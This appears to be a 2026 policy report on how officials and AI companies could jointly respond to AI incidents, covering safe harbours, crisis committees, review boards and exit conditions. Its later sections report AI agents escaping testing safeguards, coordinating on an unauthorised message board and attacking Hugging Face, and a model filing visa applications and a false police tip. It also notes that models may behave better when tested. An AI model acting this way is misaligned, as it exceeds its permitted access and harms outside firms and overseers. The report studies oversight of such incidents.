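A safe harbour protects companies from fines over incidents they report, so that officials and rival companies learn of more incidents and can act on them. Suppose companies have 50 serious incidents a year, and report 40 with a safe harbour but only 10 without one. If every four reports help others prevent one further incident, reporting prevents 10 incidents a year with the safe harbour and 2.5 without it. But if companies become careless without the threat of fines and cause eight more incidents a year, the public is worse off. Nobody has measured either effect for AI companies.

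Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent failures at AI laboratories came from faulty test environments, and that cybersecurity standards already several years old could have prevented them. If that is right, a broad safe harbour would excuse companies for skipping precautions they should have known about. Thallam suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime instead.

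Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made a related argument in EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published the day after the Force's meeting. He opposed a Senate bill on telecommunications security that would limit companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law. He thinks relaxing that pressure on companies would be dangerous while AI systems are finding software flaws at an alarming pace. The bill does not cover AI incident reports, but the concern applies to them too.

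The administration's position has another weakness. Like Sacks, Bessent prefers liability law to new safety rules. But Eastland reports that there are few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm, and legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. If agencies now hold back from enforcing that law and Congress passes no new rules, developers will face little pressure from either.

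A confidential report may also never reach the public. The administration's framework for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents their models cause before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A safe harbour would be easier to defend if companies had to publish a short account once the danger had passed.

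### Protecting the report but not the conduct

Several existing laws make it safer to report an incident without removing liability for the incident itself. Under the 2022 law on critical infrastructure, whose final rule is still pending, plaintiffs cannot use a company's report as evidence, and regulators cannot take action based solely on its contents. Both can still use the company's ordinary records. If a developer's AI agent copied customers' data, the customers could sue and demand the agent's logs, but they couldn't quote the report that the developer sent on the first night.

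This approach removes only part of the fear, because a regulator can learn from a report which logs to ask for. A company with something to hide may therefore stay silent. Penalties for not reporting can change that if they are higher than the likely penalty for the incident.

US aviation deals with the problem by having pilots and others report mistakes to NASA, which does not punish anyone. NASA has run its Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and removes names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator can still record a violation, but it normally waives the fine or licence suspension if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

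The ten-day limit, the exclusions and the separate agency would all suit AI incidents. Anonymity would work less well, because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report that a leading model had escaped and attacked a particular cloud provider might reveal whose model it was. Companies would need limits on who could read the reports and how readers could use them, similar to the Forum's list of permitted uses.

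Another approach is to reward precautions. Under an Ohio law passed in 2018, a company that followed a recognised cybersecurity standard has a defence if someone sues it over a data breach. A similar rule for AI could protect developers that had kept tamper-resistant logs and tested their isolation controls before the incident. A company that had skipped both would get no protection, however quickly it reported. But such a rule needs good standards, and the federal practices for AI incidents only date from October 2026.

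A workable safe harbour for developers would probably combine these rules. A company that reported within a day and preserved its evidence could keep the report out of court and pay a lower fine for an honest mistake. It would lose both benefits if it had hidden records or ignored earlier warnings. People it had harmed could still claim compensation. Congress would have to write the parts that bind courts, because an agency's promise not to take action does not stop anyone else from suing.

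## Who decides, and who answers for the decisions?

Companies can help respond to an AI incident without blurring responsibility if they supply the facts and one named official makes each decision. People who took no part in the response should then investigate it. Until early 2025, the United States had a legal framework that let officials and companies plan in private, and a board that investigated serious hacks. The Trump administration then abolished the framework and dismissed the board's members, and it has since replaced only the framework.

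### What a mandate has to settle

A committee's mandate is the document that sets out its job and powers. Suppose an AI agent has broken into several hospitals' networks. Its developer wants twelve hours to study the logs, the cloud provider wants to disconnect the servers immediately, and the hospitals want to keep using a scheduling service that runs on the same model. Without a mandate, they will first have to argue about who decides.

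The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) had a detailed mandate. Through it, US officials met the owners of power grids, water systems and other essential services. The table compares its rules, taken from DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022), with one possible set of rules for an AI committee. (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security.)

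| Question | CIPAC, 2022 | Possible rule for an AI committee |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a meeting? | A federal officer calls or approves it | Events defined in advance, such as uninstructed entry into an outside system |
| What may it discuss? | Security of essential services, including incident response | The current incident, but not future regulation |
| Who chairs? | Varies; in urgent cases an agency can be sole chair | An official from an agency that does not investigate the companies |
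| Do companies vote? | They join officials in reaching a consensus | No, they give evidence and technical advice |
| What may it order? | Nothing | The chair may suspend a system for 72 hours |
| Who can overrule it? | A federal officer can adjourn any meeting, and the secretary can end the council | A cabinet secretary the same day, and a court afterwards |

An AI committee would need more power than CIPAC had, because advice alone cannot stop an agent whose developer disagrees. A charter cannot grant that power, so Congress would probably have to.

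The chair should be able to act before the facts are certain. Suppose that suspending a model costs $2 million a day, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a copy is loose and doing $50 million of damage a day. The expected damage from waiting is $5 million a day, so suspension is worthwhile. If engineers search the servers and the chance falls to one in fifty, the expected damage falls to $1 million a day, and the suspension costs more than it saves. The chair should therefore have to give fresh reasons for extending an order.

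### How responsibility gets lost

It is often hard to say who caused an AI incident, even before a committee is involved. One company trains the model, another adapts it, and a third deploys it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, notes that each can plausibly claim the harm began with someone else. Their contracts often stop them from seeing each other's data, so none can trace the fault.

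A joint committee adds officials to this list. Suppose it lets the hospitals keep their scheduling service over a weekend, and the agent uses that service to steal patient records. The minister could tell parliament that the industry's best engineers advised keeping the service, and the developer could tell the court that a government committee approved the decision. Both statements would be true, and the patients would still not know whom to hold responsible.

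Consensus makes it even harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. CIPAC's records had to list who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded, but not who had argued for or against a recommendation. An AI committee should also record who proposed a measure, what evidence the companies supplied, who objected and which official decided. It could publish that record once the danger has passed. Some company engineers might speak less freely if they expected to be named, so the published version could name companies and officials but not junior staff.

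This would work only if the responsible official could understand the evidence. According to The Future Society's summary, regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the legal authority to act on it.

### Open meetings, and why companies wanted closed ones

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits how US officials may take collective advice from outsiders. Agencies must announce meetings, normally at least 15 days ahead, and generally hold them in public. They must also balance the membership and make the committee's records available. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), almost all of DHS's advisory committees had to have a fair balance of views.

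In practice the public may get little time to speak. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, the president's advisory council on infrastructure set aside ten minutes for public comments at one meeting, with a limit of three minutes per speaker. Officials can also close meetings on sensitive subjects. A charter published by CISA (2023) for another panel guaranteed only one open meeting a year.

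The Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, so the Super Intelligence Force can meet in private. It can also consult companies one at a time. A standing panel of AI companies that gave the Force joint advice would probably need to follow the Act or obtain an exemption.

CIPAC was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because Congress had let DHS create advisory bodies outside it. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) explains that this let companies discuss cyber risks candidly. If a water company described an unrepaired flaw in its pumps at a public meeting, attackers could learn of it. The exemption also let CIPAC meet without 15 days' notice, which is too long to wait during an attack.

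The public could still request CIPAC's records under the Freedom of Information Act, as a former CISA employee points out in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. The charter also required published membership lists, barred members from using the council to pursue government contracts, and made them step aside from matters in which they had an interest. DHS estimated the running costs at $1.1 million a year plus the equivalent of five full-time staff.

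### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

DHS renewed CIPAC for two years in September 2024, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended it in March 2025, about 18 months early. After that, industry councils could no longer give officials joint advice without following the 1972 Act. DHS also ended its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board that month, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The board included the heads of several leading AI companies.

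Other channels stayed open, including CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, but CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that infrastructure operators felt blindsided. The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived almost 16 months later, on 1 July 2026. DHS exempted it from the 1972 Act as well, citing the sensitivity of the subject.

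ANCHOR-CI is better suited to AI than CIPAC, which mostly grouped companies by sector. ANCHOR-CI's four kinds of council cover single sectors, several sectors, industries that do not fit a sector, and regions. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* lists cloud providers and data centre operators among the businesses that had no natural place in CIPAC. CISA could therefore set up a council of AI developers, cloud providers and hospitals without a new law, although the council could only make recommendations.

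The government also has more control over the new councils. Industry councils used to choose their own members, but the CISA director now approves or removes them. This makes it clearer who answers for the membership, but a company that criticises CISA may worry about keeping its seat. DHS left rules on ethics, meetings and records out of the founding notice. An HSToday article expected them to follow in bylaws but treated the gaps as important, even though its author runs a centre that hopes to take part in the new system.

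A reasonable compromise for an AI committee would be to close meetings during an incident and publish the decisions afterwards. The rules on records would need to be in place before the first meeting, when nobody yet knows whom the records will embarrass.

### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found at Microsoft

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to China broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code Microsoft's systems used to confirm that logins were genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked.

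The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid for a more expensive licence that logged access to its mailboxes, and on 15 June its security team noticed something odd in the logs. Customers on cheaper licences could not see those logs.

DHS gave the case to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that had begun work in 2022. The Board interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing, and finished just over seven months after DHS announced the review. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

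The Board also got Microsoft to correct the public record. On 6 September 2023 the company published what it called the probable explanation for the theft of the key. It told the Board in November that the account was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly about a correction. For six months, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the weakness. Microsoft did not know how the hackers got the key, and still did not know when the Board finished its review. An AI company investigating its own agent could make the same mistake, and outsiders without access to its logs might never notice.

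Warnings to victims had also failed, as some people ignored them or took them for spam. The Board recommended an unmistakable alert for the most serious cases. Such an alert could also help when an AI agent has entered the systems of small firms that have never heard of its developer.

In *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), Silvers, who chaired the Board, said Microsoft had agreed to carry out every recommendation and would tie senior executives' pay partly to security. He had an interest in presenting the review as a success, but a public promise about pay is easy to check.

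### Who sat in judgment?

CIPAC's company members represented their industries, while the Cyber Safety Review Board's private members served as individuals, as special government employees. The Board's private members could not tell their employers what they learned, and they had to declare their assets and sources of income. Government ethics lawyers checked for conflicts before each review.

The Board's deputy chair, who led security engineering at Google, stepped aside from the Microsoft case because the companies compete, and a handful of others also stepped aside. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, became deputy chair for the review. He had left CrowdStrike years earlier, but the firm competes with Microsoft in security software and was one of the organisations that briefed the Board. A rule against past ties would have excluded him and much of the expertise the Board needed.

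Eight of the 12 participating members were officials, and they had potential conflicts of their own. CISA and the FBI had both helped respond to the intrusion, and each had a representative on the Board. Only five of the 25 recommendations come under the heading for the US government. That may reflect where the failures were, but nobody independent of the government was responsible for checking whether it did.

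The Board could not compel anyone to give evidence. Microsoft cooperated fully, but Silvers said that some victim companies had refused to cooperate with an earlier review. He wanted Congress to grant a limited subpoena power that only the federal members could use, by a supermajority vote. This is a useful model for a joint body because private experts would have an equal say in the findings, while only officials would use the government's power to compel evidence and answer for how they used it.

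### A board that one memo could empty

In January 2025 DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The acting secretary's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. At the time, the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against phone companies.

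The review was at an early stage, and a former member expected any new members to start largely from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Another member said the Board had needed a few years to work out how to run investigations. Four senators asked DHS to re-establish the Board that May (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025).

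There was still no Board when a run of computer failures hit the United States in November 2026. Microsoft's Outlook email went down for nearly a day, aviation officials stopped flights nationwide, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went offline. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, notes that the affected organisations supplied the explanations and that nobody independent could check them. The post of National Cyber Director, formerly held by Sean Cairncross, was also vacant by 20 November.

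According to Greene's *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025), the Board was loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is much harder to remove because it was created by law rather than by executive order, as the Board was. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a similar body for AI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

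| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Act of Congress |
| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate | Officials and private experts | Five, confirmed by the Senate |
| Who starts a case? | The NTSB, under its legal duties | The homeland security secretary or CISA's director | The board |
| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | No | Yes |
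| Can it punish? | No | No | No |

The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the transportation secretary must answer each recommendation addressed to the department in writing within 90 days, so an official has to publicly accept the advice or explain why not. Courts cannot admit the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it safer for companies to cooperate.

Markey's board would examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight, so it could criticise the government as well as the companies. It would focus on hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. That scope might leave out the year's best-known case, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, unless officials count a platform for sharing AI models as critical infrastructure. It would also be a poor fit for cases where an agent makes unauthorised payments without hacking anything.

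In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The proposal does not appear to have become law.

An independent board would not contain an incident any sooner. The Microsoft review began almost two months after the State Department raised the alarm, and Silvers conceded that by the time federal agencies mobilised, "the horse was out of the barn". Such a board would help with the next incident if the evidence survives.

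### GovAI's seven changes

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI on 18 September 2026, addresses that problem, starting with the Hugging Face breach. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely with each other.

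GovAI recommended that governments:

1. **Require reports of near misses.**
2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** Many of the 2026 incidents happened before the developer had released the model, when there were no customers to complain.
3. **Require independent investigations** of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. **Require more reliable attribution of agents.** A hacked firm may see only traffic from a rented server, and it needs a way to find out whose agent was using it.
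5. **Specify what data developers must preserve.** The federal practices published in October ask for this but do not require it.
6. **Pilot safe harbours** to encourage early and candid reports.
7. **Follow up.** Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that they made them, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

The last recommendation may matter most for a crisis committee. Its members will want to disband once the harm stops, and a developer may then put off an expensive repair. A regulator with a list of promised repairs and their due dates could prevent that.

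Requiring reports of near misses is more contentious. The Future Society shared the Frontier Model Forum's concern about "excessive noise" and also favoured voluntary reporting for near misses and mandatory reporting for severe incidents. So the objection does not come only from companies that want to avoid scrutiny.

The number of reports depends on how an incident is defined. A developer that reported every blocked attempt by an agent to open a forbidden file could easily submit 1,000 reports, which would take ten analysts 20 weeks to examine if each got through five a week. Requiring individual reports only when an agent gets past the last barrier, and weekly totals for everything else, would keep the number manageable while still revealing a sudden increase in blocked attempts.

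In the meantime, companies largely make these choices themselves. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 30 November 2026) notes that companies decide how, when and what to report when an AI system breaks out, while governments demand change.

### An insurer owned by the AI companies

Another proposal would have the companies investigate each other, with their own money at stake. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani and two co-authors, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. The article argues that courts are slow and ill-equipped, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

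If five companies insure each other equally and one causes $1 billion of covered damage, each pays $200 million. Each company therefore has a good reason to ask, before any accident, whether the others' test environments are secure, and its engineers are among the few people who could judge the answers.

Members would also have reasons not to be thorough. A frank report on one company's failure could help plaintiffs, and then all five would pay more. Competitors might be too harsh on a rival, or too gentle because the next incident could be their own. The insurer would care most about harm that leads to claims, but the visa applications Anthropic's model filed caused no obvious insured loss. The cost of a very large disaster could also exceed what the members can pay.

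A mutual insurer could therefore add to public investigation but would be a poor substitute for it. For example, it could refuse to cover developers that keep inadequate logs, which might improve record-keeping faster than legislation. A public investigator would then have better evidence and, unlike the insurer, would not have to pay any of the claims.

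## When and how should a crisis committee end?

A crisis committee's end date should be set before its first meeting, and someone outside the committee should have to approve any extension. Otherwise the members decide when to stop, and they have the most reason to continue. Australia has tried to build endings into its emergency arrangements with time limits, and Germany with levels of danger.

### Why emergency bodies outlast emergencies

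Officials have little reason to close a crisis committee promptly, because they may be blamed for the next incident if they close it a month too early but are rarely blamed for keeping it open a year too long. Companies may also want to keep it, because permission to coordinate with rivals is worth money. Members also find new tasks for the committee, as those of Australia's pandemic commission did when they turned to gas pipelines.

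The economist Robert Higgs made a broader version of this argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a war or a depression, people demand action and the government takes on new powers. Afterwards it gives up some of them but not all, so each crisis leaves the government larger than it would otherwise have been. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The laws remain in force, the agencies have staff and clients who defend them, and the public gets used to measures it would once have rejected.

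An emergency power can return after the body that used it has closed. The US War Industries Board, through which business leaders helped run production in the First World War, shut down within two months of the armistice. In 1933 Hugh Johnson, who had worked with the Board for the army, took charge of the National Recovery Administration. It let industries write their own codes of competition and protected them from antitrust law, until the Supreme Court struck the codes down in 1935.

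The main objection to Higgs is that governments may grow for reasons other than crises, such as rising incomes and ageing populations. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest public sectors in the world. Some emergency measures also last because they work, such as US deposit insurance, which was introduced after the bank failures of the 1930s.

Committees can also end too early. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members in the middle of an investigation, so an exit condition needs to protect a committee that still has work to do.

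### Four kinds of exit condition

| Exit condition | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The Super Intelligence Force's 120-day window | The date arrives before the work is finished, or the body carries on regardless |
| Measured threshold | An Australian order on truckers' fuel costs, which ends when diesel falls below a set price | The measure crosses the line and then crosses back |
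| Renewal vote | The US law that protects companies sharing cyber threat data | Lawmakers let it lapse over an unrelated dispute |
| Transfer to a permanent agency | FLOW, the freight data scheme that a federal statistics bureau runs | Temporary powers become permanent without anyone deciding that they should |

The Australian order shows how a clear threshold can end rules too early. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, set rules for passing on fuel costs in road transport from 21 April 2026. According to *Global impacts*, a government guide for businesses, the order ends when the weekly average wholesale price of diesel falls below $2 a litre. The average pump price was about $1.74 on 30 June, so the order had probably ended by then. Three weeks later, diesel cost about $2.15 at the pump. Requiring the price to stay low for eight weeks would make an early end less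 likely, but it would also keep the rules in place longer when the danger has passed.

If lawmakers do nothing, a power that needs a vote to continue will end, as happened twice to the US cyber law, while a power that parliament can only cancel will stay in force.

### Australia's emergency competition law

In May 2026 Australia gave its competition regulator, the ACCC, a faster way to let rival companies cooperate in an emergency. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Bill 2026* (2026) explains that the Treasurer first declares that exceptional circumstances are causing, or are likely to cause, significant harm to the economy or consumers. The law does not define "exceptional circumstances". The ACCC can then authorise particular companies that apply, or issue a class exemption covering anyone who engages in a specified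 kind of conduct.

The time limits apply at three levels:

- **The exemptions** end no later than the declaration they depend on.
- **The declaration** lasts at most six months. The Treasurer can extend it by up to three months at a time, as often as the circumstances seem likely to continue, so six extensions would make it last two years.
- **The law** has no expiry date.

Parliament can disallow (cancel) a declaration or a class exemption, but not an authorisation for particular companies. It can disallow class exemptions only because Nick McKim of the Greens won an amendment in the Senate.

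The public may not learn of such an authorisation for a long time, because the ACCC can wait to publish its decision until seven business days after the declaration ends. Senator Jane Hume objected to a delay of seven days, but the delay could be just over a year if the Treasurer extended a declaration to a year. The government argued that early disclosure might not be in the public interest during an economic shock.

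Opposition senators mainly argued that the ACCC did not need the power. Matt Canavan said that it had granted 28 interim permissions during COVID-19, several within 24 hours, according to the debates in Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Act 2026* (2026). The government replied that the existing process was "burdensome and slow". It had a point, because the senators' figures start from the day an application arrives and leave out the time companies spend preparing it. In the oil companies' case that March, preparation took longer than the decision. Mallesons' *Cooperation in a Crisis* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that during COVID-19 each business or industry group had to apply separately, a step that a class exemption removes.

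The senators had a stronger argument when they asked why a law made for a fuel crisis had no end date. The Senate rejected Canavan's amendment to repeal the main powers on 2 July 2026, and another to stop the government backdating exemptions to 1 April. The government answered that each declaration expires and that parliament can disallow it. That limits how long each use of the power lasts, but the power itself remains available to every future Treasurer.

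Canavan also worried that backdating could protect the fuel companies the ACCC was investigating. The ACCC had announced its investigation on 19 March, and no exemption can apply before 1 April, so backdating could not excuse the conduct that prompted the investigation. It could still cover similar conduct from 1 April onward.

Senator Susan McDonald said that when floods cut off the city of Cairns, an exemption and government flights kept the two largest supermarket chains supplied, while butchers and greengrocers had no way to get stock. This is one person's account, but it resembles Project Airbridge, where the goods went to the distributors' existing customers. The longer an exemption lasts, the more customers small firms may lose for good.

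The bill passed both houses in 12 days without a committee inquiry. The opposition had asked for one that would report by 22 June. The Treasurer's declaration, which covers supply disruption from the Middle East conflicts, took effect on 23 June, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC issues first ‘exceptional circumstances’ class exemption* (2026). Parliament could therefore have held the inquiry and passed the bill soon afterwards, perhaps delaying use of the power by days or weeks.

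The ACCC then issued a class exemption for every sector of the economy, backdated to 23 June and running until 22 December 2026. Companies do not have to apply for it, so its use is harder to trace than that of an authorisation, and there seems to be no public count of the businesses using it. The ACCC (2026) had promised safeguards so that "coordination goes no further than necessary", but that is hard to check when the exemption covers the whole economy.

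The Treasurer must now decide whether to extend the declaration. In late November only about 1% of service stations lacked diesel, which is a reason to end the declaration. But diesel cost 43% more than before the war, which could count as continuing harm. Shortages are the better test for this power, because rivals who pool deliveries can move fuel to empty stations but cannot lower the world price. The law does not require the Treasurer to use either measure.

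### Germany's three levels

Germany's emergency plan for gas has three levels: early warning, alert and emergency. At the first level, a crisis team of officials and energy suppliers meets at the economy ministry, according to the German Federal Government's *FAQs* (2022). The team uses daily reports from gas grid operators and advises the ministry. At the emergency level, the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, decides who gets the remaining gas.

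| Date | Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2022 | Early warning declared | Russia demanded payment in roubles |
| 23 June 2022 | Raised to alert | Russian companies were cutting deliveries in stages |
| 1 July 2025 | Lowered to early warning | More suppliers, new import terminals and lower prices |

Germany's minister, Robert Habeck, declared the early warning before there was a shortage. Storage was about 25% full, but he said supplies were still sufficient, DW reported. The plan allowed this because the criterion for the first level requires judgment. Freshfields (2022), a law firm, quotes it as requiring concrete, serious and reliable signs that an event may occur that would probably make supply much worse. The ministry can declare either of the first two levels with a press statement, according to Luther (2026), another law firm. It can also skip a level if the danger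 is urgent, according to the energy industry association BDEW (2022).

Germany moved from early warning to alert on its gas supply in 85 days, but took just over three years to move back. Wehrmann (2025) reported in *Germany sets gas supply alert to lowest level* that gas stores were close to full by November 2022 and that related measures, such as keeping extra coal-fired power stations available, had ended in 2024. The alert therefore lasted at least six months longer than some of the measures it was supposed to justify.

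The ministry kept the early warning in 2025 because it could not rule out risks to supply entirely. No country that imports gas can rule them out, so this reason could justify keeping the lowest alert level forever. The early warning still applied in summer 2026, more than four years after Habeck declared it, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Current status of gas supply in Germany*. The burden on companies is probably small, since the level mostly requires them to monitor and report. But people learn little from a warning that is never lifted, and by 2026 this one covered the aftermath of one crisis and the start of another.

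A numerical threshold would not necessarily have worked better. On 1 November 2026, Germany's gas stores were 61.5% full against a target of about 70%, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany widely misses winter gas storage target, fuelling calls for mandatory filling* (2026). The ministry said this did not threaten the winter's supply. Klaus Müller, the head of the Bundesnetzagentur, said the targets were no longer imperative but warned that low stores could raise prices. Germany can now import liquefied gas by sea, so the same percentage no longer indicates the same risk as in 2022.

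The storage operators' association wanted binding rules, which would benefit its members. *Germany orders state-owned gas importer to increase storage filling* (Wehrmann and Wettengel, 2026) reported that the government had already ordered a state-owned importer to store 8 terawatt-hours by mid-December. The government was also planning to replace the targets with a strategic reserve. Thresholds need regular review, and companies that would profit from a stricter threshold should not set it.

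### What would end an AI emergency?

An AI incident may have no obvious end. The developer may want to keep selling the model that caused it, and if the model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw the copies. The table shows tests of five possible exit conditions for an AI committee, using illustrative numbers.

| Possible condition | If the developer hosts the model | If the weights are public |
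|---|---|---|
| No new linked attack for 30 days | Useful if monitoring is good | Attacks may never stop completely |
| Every running copy found and shut down | Developer and cloud providers can check | Impossible |
| No repeat of the failure in 3,000 outside test runs | Useful before a restart | Old copies stay in use |
| 95% of vulnerable systems repaired | Useful if the incident exploited a software flaw | Probably the best available measure |
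| No new joint decision for 30 days | Easy to measure | Easy to measure |

A quiet period is good evidence that an incident is over only if monitoring would probably have detected any remaining threat. Suppose a hidden copy of an escaped agent has a 10% chance of being detected each day. The chance of missing it for 14 days is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%, and for 30 days about 4%. If the daily chance is only 1%, the chance of missing it for 30 days is still 74%. The World Health Organization normally waits 42 days after the last Ebola case before declaring an outbreak over, because that is twice the longest incubation period. An agent has no incubation period on which to base such a rule, and a copy could sit unused on a rented server for a year.

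Clean test runs don't prove that a failure has been fixed. If the failure does not recur in 3,000 independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 0.1%. But a model that handles a million such tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. It might also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Passing the test could therefore justify restarting the model with tighter limits while the developer keeps monitoring it.

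When a model's weights are public, repair rates are the most useful measure because they depend on the defenders. If attackers use a downloaded model to exploit a flaw in hospital software, officials can count how many hospitals have installed the fix. A single percentage can mislead, because repairing 95% of 20,000 servers still leaves 1,000 exposed. If most of those belong to small hospitals, a committee with a 95% target would end while its weakest members still needed help, so essential services need a separate target.

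The last condition tests whether the committee is still useful, without requiring anyone to prove that the danger has gone. A committee that has made no joint decisions for a month is probably only monitoring, which a permanent agency can do. But members who want to keep their seats could invent small decisions, and a developer that wants the committee to end could block real ones, so an official outside the committee should judge which decisions count.

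These measures work better with a deadline. The committee's powers could lapse after 30 days unless a cabinet secretary renewed them and published the reason and the latest figures. After two renewals, or 90 days in total, only Congress could extend them. Any exemption from competition law would end on the same day as the powers, so that rival companies could not keep coordinating after the officials left. Unfinished repairs would pass to a regulator.

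The contact list, rehearsals and agreed triggers should stay in place after the committee's powers lapse. If members can reconvene within an hour, ending the committee a little early does much less damage, and officials have less reason to keep it running just in case.

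## Would a committee have shortened the AI incidents of 2026?

A joint committee might have helped save three days to a week in tracing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the case of a false police tip from an Anthropic model, it could have saved one or two of almost twelve weeks. It would probably have changed little about the visa applications, because most of that delay seems to have been inside Anthropic. Software firms were already coordinating privately on the flaws in the programming language PHP, and the hard part was keeping a secret among nearly 100 of them.

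The PHP case stretches the definition of an AI incident, because no AI system caused the harm. Researchers used AI to find the flaws, and defenders feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them. The case belongs here because the July coordination group exists for this kind of emergency.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to joint decision | Decision to effect |
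|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 4 days at most for Hugging Face, 10 for OpenAI | 3 days to a public warning | None, Hugging Face acted alone | Agents lost access on 13 July |
| Visa applications | Unclear, the first ones date from May | Disclosed in October | None | Nothing to undo |
| Police tip | About 10 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | None | Police could discard the tip |
| PHP flaws | First signs in 2024, working attack in August 2026 | Same day | About 10 weeks, including writing the fix | Hours for some servers, never for others |

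### Hugging Face: whose agents were they?

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face traced the AI agents' first recoverable action to the early hours of 9 July. The agents reached Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, after about 17,600 actions. On 16 July it announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it but did not name their developer.

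OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realising that the agents were its own. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* shows how the two companies worked this out. On 19 July OpenAI found evidence of an attack inside its own systems and began revoking the login credentials involved. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke more. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI then understood that both companies were investigating the same incident. They issued a joint statement on 21 July, according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

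OpenAI had plenty of evidence before then. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the agents' behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs in the weeks before it. The research group METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A committee would not have found that message board, and if an official had asked OpenAI in June whether its agents were under control, the company could have honestly said yes.

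A committee could have helped from 13 July, when Hugging Face could have called a duty officer. The officer could then have asked every major developer to check for traffic to Hugging Face since 9 July. OpenAI took four days to make the connection after the public announcement. If it had taken as long after a private alert on 13 July, it would have known on 17 July, three days sooner. A specific question about dates and addresses might have produced an answer within hours, saving almost a week.

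Those days would not have helped Hugging Face much, because it had already stopped the intrusion. They would have mattered more to the other outside firms whose systems the agents had accessed, because OpenAI did not start revoking credentials until 19 July. It is unclear whether the agents did further damage in that week.

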